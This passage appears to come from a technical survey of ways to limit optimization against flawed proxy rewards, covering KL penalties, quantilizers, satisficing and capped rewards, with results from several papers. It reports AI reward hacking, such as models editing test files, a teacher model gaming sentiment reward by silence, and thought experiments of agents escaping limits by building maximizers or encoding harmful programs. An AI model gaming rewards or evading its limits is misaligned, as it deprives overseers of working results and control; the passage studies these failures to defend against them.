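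Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. A search for high-scoring strings found only extremely improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02. So heavy tails probably don't explain the reward hacking observed so far. Kwa and colleagues suspect it happens because errors and true reward are not independent, as when a reward model overrates long answers.

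Their results give the KL penalty a smaller role than its users might expect, because it fails against heavy-tailed errors and isn't needed against independent light-tailed ones. They conclude that it can't be the only reason training on human feedback has worked. A bounded reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, just as it restores the cap of exp(1/β).

### A reference model that only imitates people

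Cohen and colleagues question the assumption behind all of this, that the reference model is a safe place to start, because a pretrained language model only predicts what people would do. When its training data doesn't cover a situation, a good predictor must assign some probability to actions that people would never take.

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives simpler explanations more weight. One explanation is that people act normally. Another is that they act normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both fit the past data equally well. If the second explanation takes 20 more bits to describe, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first.

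An agent could therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximizing its reward. The switch would add about 13.9 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the agent kept maximizing. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before run out extremely slowly.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral, an open language model, play a teacher talking to a student. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's replies were then empty too, and the sentiment scorer gave each one a neutral 0.5.

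Almost all the KL divergence came at the start of the conversation. After a few silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as common. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher followed the same strategy less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

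Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. The trained model was probably further from real people than from the model that imitates them. The experiment had only a few runs and a harmless exploit, so it supports the mechanism but not the more alarming conclusion about agents that escape human control.

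The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible explanations of people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If one of these explanations is correct, a model that stays within b nats of this imitator also stays within b nats of the people it imitates. But nobody knew how to build an efficient version, and an imitator that is uncertain about everything would keep asking for help.

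### Sentences and plans

Critics also object that the penalty constrains a model's sentences but not its plans. A model could explain in fluent, natural prose why it is going to edit the test file, and the prose would incur almost no penalty.

A KL penalty loose enough to permit a slight change in writing style also leaves plenty of room for cheating. If the reference model cheats by editing the test file in 1% of attempts, doing so every time adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence. A style change that adds only 0.02 nats per token adds 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. Long reasoning has the same problem, since it moves a model far from its starting point for good reasons, and the penalty applies equally to useful and harmful changes.

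But a limit on the total divergence over a whole episode does constrain plans. As long as the environment responds to the same actions in the same way, the distribution of outcomes can't diverge more from the original than the distribution of complete episodes does. The objection is strongest when a penalty averages the divergence over many steps, because small changes at each step can then add up to a very different outcome.

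Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated insulin pump. The proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so the trained controller gives slightly less at each step than the reference controller would. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. They propose penalizing differences in the situations the two controllers reach, as well as in what they do there. This change makes no difference for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because the reply is the whole outcome.

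They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)² under the old distribution Q. This penalizes making rare things common much more heavily. Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 100. In the heavy-tailed example, moving to more extreme rewards made the KL divergence approach zero, whereas the chi-squared divergence stays at 100.

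On the insulin task, where scores closer to zero are better, the reference controller scored −72.6, and training with no penalty lowered the score to −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, which prevented that drop but did not improve on the reference controller. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward in the situations that the reference model encounters. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and call the chi-squared divergence D. Then

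gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) × D)) / c.

With c = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and D = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. With D = 4, the lower limit on the change in true reward is −0.25, so the model might be worse than before.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak and calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with the assumed correlation. In the same example, their lower limit is 0.8 instead of 0.5 for D = 1, and still slightly negative for D = 4. They train the model to maximize this worst case, and their method had better worst-case results than that of Laidlaw and colleagues across five simulated tasks.

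Both methods need information that developers of language models don't have. The true reward is hidden, so a developer has to guess its correlation with the proxy. Another neural network usually has to estimate the divergence between situations, and the protection depends on how accurate that estimate is. Neither guarantee covers situations that the reference model never reaches. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad there.

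## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and at what cost?

A quantilizer directly caps the probability of every behaviour, whatever its reward, whereas a KL penalty caps the probability of an exploit only if the reward is bounded. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the design in her 2016 paper *Quantilizers*. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of her work, illustrates the problem with maximizing through the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. Taylor's design is a compromise between such a maximizer and a human trader.

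### The top fraction, chosen at random

A q-quantilizer takes a base distribution over actions, a proxy reward and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a share q of the base probability. It picks at random from those, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the base distribution could produce.

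Suppose the assistant that recommends a supplier starts from the habits of human advisers. The table gives the overseer's approval for four kinds of recommendation and how often a 0.1-quantilizer and a maximizer would choose each.

| Recommendation | Base distribution | Approval | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that her superiors would dislike a delay | 1% | 95 | 10% | 100% |
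| Leaves out the main drawback | 4% | 90 | 40% | 0% |
| Puts the best reason first, the drawback last | 20% | 80 | 50% | 0% |
| Sets out the costs plainly | 75% | 70 | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows account for 5% of the base probability, so the quantilizer takes the other 5% from the third row. Average approval is 73 for the human advisers, 85.5 for the quantilizer and 95 for the maximizer.

Suppose the hint does 100 units of harm that the approval score misses, and leaving out the drawback does 10 units. On average, the human advisers then do 1.4 units of hidden harm, the quantilizer does 14 and the maximizer does 100. The quantilizer is much safer than the maximizer, but half of its recommendations are still misleading or manipulative.

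### The proof of the cap

The quantilizer did exactly ten times as much hidden harm as the advisers, and with q = 0.1 it could not have done more. Write D(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. If the action lies wholly inside the top fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/q. If it straddles the boundary, as the third row does, Q(a) is smaller than that, and if it lies below the boundary, Q(a) is zero. So in every case

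Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × average cost under D.

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from its base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the hidden harms are.

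Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average proxy reward. Any rule that gave some action a probability above D(a)/q would break the guarantee, because all the hidden cost might lie in that action. A quantilizer achieves the most proxy reward possible within this cap because it gives the best-scoring actions the maximum probability until the total reaches 1.

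If the base distribution produces an exploit once in a million answers, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even with more computing power, a better search, or a scoring error that gives the exploit a reward of a billion.

### Best-of-100 has the same cap

Best-of-100 also has no more than a 0.01% chance of returning this exploit. A developer can build a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing N answers and picking at random from the best N/100. Best-of-100 is the version that draws the fewest answers, since with N = 100 there is only one answer to pick.

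The two methods diverge as N grows. A sample of N answers contains, on average, N × p copies of an exploit with base probability p. A random pick from the best 1% selects any particular copy with probability at most 100/N, so the chance of returning the exploit is at most 100p, regardless of N. If p is one in a million and N is a million, keeping the single best answer returns the exploit about 63% of the time, while picking at random from the best 10,000 returns it at most 0.01% of the time.

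Best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantilizer have the same cap but differ slightly. About 37% of the time, none of best-of-100's draws is in the top 1%, so it returns a lower-ranked answer. Its average answer ranks at the 99.0th percentile, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. It also stays closer to the base distribution, with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats instead of 4.6, so a developer who compared only KL divergence would miss that the two have the same worst case.

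The more important difference is that drawing more samples as computing gets cheaper loosens the limit in best-of-n but not in a quantilizer. But anyone who can edit a configuration file can lower q, and a logged cap of n = 100 gives as good a guarantee as a fixed q.

### Which kinds of error it suits

A guarantee relative to the base distribution is useful only if the quantilizer does better than simple imitation. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when this happens. Carey treats the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages no worse than −k in human demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must demonstrate it instead. He compares strategies by their worst case over all hidden rewards that fit this assumption.

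If the proxy never underrates an action, the hidden part is never positive, and a q-quantilizer guarantees its average proxy reward minus k/q. Suppose proxy scores in the demonstrations are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 0.5.

| q | Average proxy reward | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
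| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

Here q = 0.1 is the best setting, but the best setting depends on k, which a developer can't measure directly because the loss is hidden. If k were 5 instead of 0.5, a 0.1-quantilizer would guarantee only 45, the same as imitation.

The guarantee also weakens when the proxy scores some actions too low. The demonstrations may have looked harmless on average because hidden gains in some offset hidden losses in others, and the quantilizer may have discarded the ones with the gains. If the hidden part can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q. With c = 10 and k back at 0.5, the guarantee at q = 0.1 drops from 90 to 0. The best setting would then be a gentler one, about q = 0.46, with a guarantee of 64.

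Carey proves that quantilization is never the best choice when hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not. Imitation guarantees the average proxy reward of the demonstrations minus k, and full optimization guarantees the highest proxy reward minus the largest possible loss. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two amounts. If neither gains nor losses have a limit, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

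Ordinary life may resemble that last case more than it seems to. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose that, through long chains of events, half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good and half do 1,000 units of harm. People who act without knowing which is which have no effect on average. A 0.5-quantilizer whose proxy happens to prefer the harmful half does 1,000 units of harm every time. The cap allows this because gross harm has only doubled, but the good that used to offset the harm is gone. So the assumption that hidden reward is never positive fits a narrow task with a few known ways to go wrong better than it fits an agent acting freely in the world.

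Carey's theorems also rule out some designs that seem similar. One such agent chooses the single action that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. If actions vary continuously, as the angle of a joint does, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so the demonstrations put no limit on how harmful the chosen action might be.

### Three games

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, with a proxy in each that invites exploitation.

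- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly. The proxy rewards it at every step for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward. The proxy rewards leaning forward at the ankle.
- In Video Pinball, the player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce forever. The proxy is the game's own score.

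Agents trained to maximize the three proxies exploited all of them. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recorded human games by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate the highest-ranked games, whereas an imitator learned from all the recordings.

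The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in every game, although the theory does not guarantee this for any of them. They clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper with q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than the imitator, so the safety there came from copying people, and the quantilizers' selection reduced it.

Video Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave the quantilizer any guarantee, because the hidden part of the reward there is never positive. The disappointing result is likely due in part to a lack of data. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper but only 380 for Video Pinball, and the top 1% of 380 is about four games. The theorems assume that the quantilizer knows the base distribution exactly, but a network trained on a handful of examples only approximates it. The evidence is also thin, with five training runs per setting,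 and the paper is inconsistent about which values of q Carey tested. The description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01.

### Deliberate randomness and plain noise

The random actions an agent takes in ordinary training may not make it safer in the way a quantilizer's random choices can. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Suppose one action leads to a state with a true reward of 0.99, and 99 other actions all lead to a corrupt state, where the agent observes a reward of 1 but the true reward is 0. An agent that maximizes observed reward and sometimes acts at random spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because nearly all its random actions lead there too. The paper's quantilizer chooses at random among high-reward *states* rather than among actions, so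 it picks the good state half the time.

They also prove a bound for a simple setting where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true reward. Let f be the share of states that are corrupt, and let the agent choose at random among states whose observed reward is at least 1 − √f. If f is 0.1%, that threshold is about 0.97. At least 3.2% of all states pass it, so at most 0.1/3.2, or about 3.2%, of the passing states are corrupt. The agent's true reward is therefore on average at least 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, which is within about 0.06 of the best possible result. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can lose almost all of the available reward.

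In the experiments, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. Each grid had one corrupt tile and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning earned a true reward of 0.03 or less on every grid because it settled on the corrupt tile. On the grid with four goals, the quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. The theorem's recommended threshold gave the worst result on that grid, where good states were not plentiful. Results also varied widely between runs, since a quantilizer that happens to choose the corrupt tile stays there.

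### A base distribution that nobody can vouch for

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution. If that distribution is dangerous, a quantilizer can be up to 1/q times as dangerous. Developers can't write down a list of safe actions with their probabilities, so the obvious substitute is a model trained to imitate people. But such a model also gives some probability to things that people would never do, as Cohen and colleagues argue about the KL penalty. If people would use an exploit once in a million attempts but the imitator uses it once in ten thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer built on the imitator may use it in 1% of attempts.

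Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator, which asks for help when its explanations of people's behaviour disagree, would close this gap if anyone could build an efficient version. As long as one of those explanations is correct, the imitator is no more likely than a real person to take any action other than asking for help, so the quantilizer's cap of 1/q would again apply relative to people.

Even an accurate imitator of people is a poor base for a quantilizer when people seldom complete the task honestly. Suppose the imitator solves a hard programming task 0.1% of the time, passes the test by cheating 0.9% of the time, and otherwise fails. The passing attempts make up the top 1%, so a 0.01-quantilizer, which samples from them, cheats nine times out of ten.

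Difficult tasks also weaken the guarantee. If the base distribution produces a brilliant answer with probability s, a quantilizer needs a q of no more than 2s to return one half the time. At q = 2s, an exploit with base probability p can appear up to p/(2s) of the time. If brilliant answers have a base probability of one in a thousand and the exploit one in a million, the exploit can appear up to 0.05% of the time. If both have a base probability of one in a million, it can appear up to half the time. A quantilizer is therefore both safe and useful when good answers are much more common than exploits, but not when the two are equally rare.

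Some critics also worry about a language model's very rare outputs. A model asked to write as an expert biologist will usually imitate a plausible biologist. The best of a billion samples might instead come from the model imitating something its training data made conceivable but unlikely, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the AI alignment discussion forum LessWrong, raises the related problem that if a good long-term future is very improbable on present trends, a quantilizer that stays near those trends will tend to fall short of it.

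Taylor suggested a partial answer, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. The designer would require low impact only in some restricted domain, hoping to get much of the benefit of maximization without a proportional rise in harm. The designer would have to know which domain matters.

### Is a quantilizer just a small optimizer?

A broader criticism is that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = 1/1,000,000. Researchers had already considered making AI systems safe by restricting their output, and most thought it inadequate. Critics conclude that if quantilization amounts to the same thing, it is inadequate too.

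The argument has two halves. First, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, so that one described in n bits has a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ, the best n-bit strategy is common enough that a quantilizer with a q of about that size must do at least as well. Second, if a fixed program draws a long list of strategies from the base distribution, one of the top 1 in 2ⁿ will probably appear among the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Specifying its position takes about n bits, so an optimizer with that many bits can match the quantilizer.

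Both halves hold only up to a constant number of extra bits, which the optimizer needs, for example, to describe the program that generates the list. This constant is negligible when n is in the millions but not when n is 6.6. Ten extra bits multiply the number of available strategies by about 1,000, which would undo most of the restriction in a 0.01-quantilizer.

The comparison also concerns proxy reward, not harm. An optimizer limited to a few bits always sends the message with the highest proxy reward, even if that message starts a disaster. A quantilizer is still subject to the cap. Picking the best of 100 random samples from human behaviour conveys 6.6 bits, but this has the same cap, so the equivalence is rather reassuring in that case. If the base distribution instead consists of unchecked short computer programs, the critics are right that q alone is little reassurance.

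### Caps that multiply

An agent that acts many times can quantilize each step or the whole plan, but quantilizing each step gives a much weaker guarantee. With q = 0.1, each step can be up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular five-step sequence can become up to 100,000 times as likely. A harmful five-step plan with a base probability of one in a million could then occur 10% of the time, even though no single step looks unusual. Quantilizing the whole plan would limit that probability to one in 100,000.

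In one thought experiment, an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution assigns each a probability of one half. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The system could choose its trades to write a dangerous program one bit at a time, even though each trade would be at most twice as likely as under the base distribution.

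A developer could compensate by having the agent optimize less at each step. To keep the total multiplier at 10, q must be about 0.63 for each of five steps, or about 0.98 for each of 100 steps. With a q of 0.98, the agent does little more than imitate people. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this problem, and for some tasks it is easy. A coding agent can attempt a task a hundred times in separate copies of the software, and the developer can pick from the finished attempts. But an agent running a company cannot carry out a hundred plans and keep one of the results, so it would need to predict how each complete plan will turn out.

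The bound doesn't worsen with more steps if the steps don't affect one another and the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost at each step. Each of those costs can grow at most 1/q-fold, so the total can't grow by more than that either. The thought experiment violates this assumption because no trade does any harm alone.

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy extended the additive case to environments in which one step affects the next. She used a finite Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The hidden cost attaches to states, and the agent maximizes

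average reward − η × (the largest ratio, over all states, of how often it visits the state to how often the reference policy does),

where η sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Like a quantilizer, this protects against every way of spreading the hidden cost over states. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

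Kosoy's method would catch the trading system only if the description of each state included the recorded file. In that case, any policy that reliably produced a file containing that particular program would incur an enormous penalty, because the reference policy would almost never produce one. A full enough description of the world solves this in principle, but it requires far too many states to compute with. Kosoy's result also assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works.

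Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing at random among high-reward policies may achieve nothing, because a thousand policies might all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Their general agent therefore gives each policy its own set of states, with no overlap between sets, and requires the policy to collect reward from every state in its set. The agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. When a policy draws its reward from many states, it is very unlikely that most of them are corrupt.

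This gives a guarantee for a wide range of environments, but often a weak one. An agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding places collects little from each, so the guaranteed reward may be close to zero. The agent would also have to estimate the value of every possible policy, which the researchers themselves call impractical. LessWrong's *Quantilization* likewise describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build. That seems too pessimistic about single answers, for which ordinary sampling is enough, but it is fair for long sequences of actions in the real world.

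### Turning the setting up

Lowering q makes a system more useful at first, so its operators have a reason to keep lowering it. Suppose they start at q = 0.01, cut it tenfold each time they want better results, and test 100 outputs at every setting. Suppose also that the system's possible outputs include the one-in-a-million exploit, which gets the highest score.

| q | Exploit's share of outputs | Chance of seeing it in 100 tests |
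|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 100% |

There is about a 90% chance that the first two settings both pass their tests. After two more cuts, a tenth of all outputs are exploits, and after another, all of them are. The operators can notice an exploit such as a flattering reply at the third setting and go back, but if the exploit is an attack on the company's own servers, noticing the first one may be too late.

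Best-of-n shares this weakness, because raising the number of draws has much the same effect as lowering q. The advantage of stating q is that someone can set a lower limit in advance and check whether the operators have kept to it. Carey's formula suggests where to set that limit, but only if the developer can estimate the hidden losses in the demonstrations.

### Will it build something that doesn't quantilize?

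A capable agent might also escape its limit by building another agent. This objection was raised on LessWrong against satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough. Building a maximizer is often good enough, so a satisficer may do so. A quantilizer is less exposed because the cap applies to building a maximizer as it does to any other action. If people in the base distribution would build one once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000.

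That protection depends on how rare the act is in the base distribution, and engineers run optimization software every day. If 1% of the base distribution's solutions to a problem involve starting an automated search with no limit on its effort, and those solutions score best, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose one of them every time. The definition of a quantilizer does not require the search it starts to be a quantilizer too.

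A deeper objection applies to agents that can rewrite themselves. For any fixed reward function, a random mixture of actions is the best choice only if every action in it is equally good. Otherwise the agent would do better by dropping the worse ones. A sufficiently capable agent would notice this and remove its own randomness.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* raises this objection and answers it by changing the agent's goal. The agent assumes only that its proxy is close to the true reward on average under the base distribution, and it maximizes the reward it would get in the worst case consistent with that assumption. Suppose plans A and B each have a base probability of 50%, with proxy scores of 10 and 10.5. The average hidden loss is at most 1, but it could all fall on one plan, which would then lose 2. Choosing B guarantees only 8.5, while tossing a coin guarantees 9.25 on average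 because it avoids the bad plan half the time. The agent therefore has a reason to keep randomizing, even though B has the higher proxy score.

The work proves that this kind of agent never expects to gain by replacing its goal with another, provided that it revises the goal in a particular way as it learns. This revision is awkward to compute because it depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. How hard the agent optimizes depends on how it measures the proxy's errors. Measuring them by their average size leads to quantilization, while other measures lead to harder optimization, up to choosing the single best action that the base distribution allows.

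So a stable quantilizer is possible in theory, but the agent would need this specific kind of doubt about its goal, which no known training method reliably produces. Today, a developer would more likely quantilize a language model with separate code that samples answers and picks one. The limit then doesn't depend on the model's goals, as long as the model can't edit the code.

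## Do satisficing goals and capped rewards limit optimization?

Satisficing limits how good a result has to be, while a quantilizer limits how much more common any behaviour can become. Herbert Simon used the idea of satisficing in 1956 to describe how people choose. In AI safety, the term refers to three different designs.

- A bounded goal has a maximum. Once one car is pink, for example, more pink cars add nothing to the agent's score.
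- A threshold rule accepts any plan whose expected score is high enough.
- A capped reward is a training signal that stops rising at some level, so outputs that score above the cap earn nothing extra.

Bounded goals and threshold rules govern how an agent plans, while a capped reward acts on the algorithm that trains it.

### A goal with a maximum

Suppose an agent's goal is worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it maximizes the probability of success and prefers a plan that works with probability 0.9999 to one that works with probability 0.999.

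If each extra inspection halves the remaining chance of failure, ten inspections raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.999999, and an eleventh would raise it again. Further inspections would keep increasing the score, so giving it a maximum does not limit the effort spent on raising it.

Penalizing the agent for effort can stop this. If each inspection carries a penalty of 0.0001, the agent stops after three, because a fourth would add only about 0.00006. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent might do. An agent penalized for its own inspections but not for other people's has a reason to make other people inspect instead.

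A bounded goal rules out gambles on enormous payoffs. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) compared two ways of setting a limit of nine for an agent that makes paperclips. Suppose a plan has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, an average of ten. An agent that only needs to expect nine paperclips would accept the plan. An agent that counts paperclips up to nine and ignores the rest would value the plan at almost nothing and make nine paperclips instead, though it might then recount them forever.

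### A rule that accepts anything good enough

With a threshold rule, the agent doesn't need to recount. If it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car, it can paint the car once and stop. But it could also accept a plan to surround the car with armed guards, which succeeds with probability 0.99999999. The rule is incomplete until someone decides how the agent chooses among the plans that pass.

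Armstrong argues that becoming a maximizer will usually be an acceptable plan for a satisficer. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score, so it does at least as well as a satisficer in the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. If the task is complicated and the agent can easily edit its own code, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest acceptable plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very good rules prevent this.

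The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, a weaker claim than the post's title. If its present plan meets its target, the satisficer has no reason to prefer the change. Another commenter therefore looked for a case where only the change would meet the target. Sally, a satisficer who needs to expect at least nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten.

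Sally's threshold is nine, so she knows that she would accept the nine, and she expects only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her threshold.

The example depends on a demanding threshold, because nine is the most any player can expect from this game. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally would not need to rewrite herself. She could also avoid rewriting herself by committing in advance to a whole strategy, including refusing the nine. She would then act like a maximizer in this game, but in an easier game she could still choose freely among strategies that meet her threshold.

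A threshold that no option can meet causes a different problem. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. If the threshold is too high, the agent keeps exploring without settling on an option. The paper compares a fixed threshold with one that the agent adjusts based on what it observes. Adjusting the threshold makes sense when the designer doesn't know what is achievable, but a threshold that rises whenever the agent finds something better would not limit a more capable agent.

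The deeper weakness of satisficing is that it lacks reflective stability. A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent using it approves of continuing to use it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also refuse to replace it. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer would build a maximizer as readily as another satisficer.

This can happen without an agent rewriting itself. An agent that schedules deliveries might write a program that takes the highest-ranked route, since that is as easy to write as one that takes a random acceptable route. A ban on building maximizers would need a definition that separates dangerous maximizers from ordinary software like this.

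Armstrong also tried to design an agent that must keep its expected score above the threshold in future. He found that the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

### A training reward that stops rising

A cap on the training reward limits optimization more directly. Once all attempts at a task reach the cap, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from the task.

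The pressure weakens before that point. If a model reaches the cap in 99% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group reach it about 92% of the time. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If reaching the cap earns 1 and failing earns 0, a successful attempt by this model scores only 0.01 above the average, but in a large group the division raises that to about 0.1.

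A reward cap removes the advantage of scoring above the cap. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 and a flattering one scores 2. Without a cap, training favours the flattering answer, but a cap of 1 gives both answers the same reward.

However, capping a reward doesn't limit how a model earns it. The Qwen team's coding agent and the puzzle-solving models of Khalifa and colleagues both hacked pass-or-fail rewards, which are already capped.

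Uncertainty also matters here, as it does for the agent with the pink car. Training responds to average reward, so it favours a more reliable method even when no single attempt can score above 1. Suppose an exploit always passes and honest work passes 90% of the time. If each training step weights behaviours by their pass rates, the ratio of exploits to honest work grows by about 11% per step. If the exploit starts a thousand times rarer, it becomes equally common after 66 steps. If honest work passes 99% of the time, this takes about 690 steps.

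### Setting the cap by measurement

A cap is useful only if it lies below the point where the proxy stops tracking the true reward. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) looked for these points in systems that combine several reward models, each scoring a different quality of the text. Correlations between the reward models strongly affected where the points lay. A safe limit measured for one reward model alone may therefore be wrong for the combination.

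Moskovitz and colleagues' training method adjusts the weight on each reward model during training to keep that model's score in the range where it is still a useful guide. This improved evaluation results. They also developed a way to search for the limits of that range during a single training run.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers first trained models with no KL penalty and plotted their proxy scores against a gold evaluator's scores to find the proxy score to use as the limit. They then trained a model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to its starting point.

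In the ideal case, this method gives the same solution as an ordinary KL penalty whose strength, β, produces the target score, so it amounts to choosing β by measurement. It misses any flaws that the gold evaluator misses, and it still allows a few extreme outputs because the target applies to the average score.

### Bounded rewards in practice

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested caps more directly by setting fixed limits on the reward while training Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google. Lower caps reduced the proxy reward but improved the answers, as judged by another language model.

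They then compared several ways of reshaping the reward. Their own method subtracts the score of a reference answer, then applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward rises quickly as an answer's score first exceeds the reference, then levels off. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, one that scores five points higher earns 0.993, and one that scores ten points higher earns 0.99995.

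Fu and colleagues trained each model for one pass through the data, then compared it with its starting point on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, adjusting for answer length.

| Reward during training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
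| Sigmoid of the difference from reference answers | 70.8% |

Clipping gave no protection, probably because its ceiling depends on the model's recent average score and so rises as the model learns to score higher. Rescaling did almost as well as the sigmoid without flattening at the top, so flattening can't be the only thing that helps.

The sigmoid is also a weaker limit than a fixed ceiling, above which a higher score adds no reward even for a perfect optimizer. With one reference answer, the sigmoid leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so an exploit that had the highest raw score still has the highest reward. The KL penalty barely limits this, because its weight of 0.005 would let an output become exp(200) times as likely as before. The sigmoid protects by making the last improvements add so little reward that ordinary training barely optimizes for them, but a better optimizer could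 still do so.

Some of the benefit may come from more stable training rather than less reward hacking. The training algorithm in the main experiments uses a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and very large rewards make the critic unstable. When Fu and colleagues trained the larger Gemma2-9B on raw scores, the answers first got worse while the proxy reward rose, a sign of reward hacking. Later the proxy reward collapsed too, which looks more like a training failure. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and made little difference to Qwen3-4B.

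The sigmoid also did little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main advantage was that it kept the model good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. In these experiments, they could stop when the reward curve levelled off, without needing a gold evaluator to decide when.

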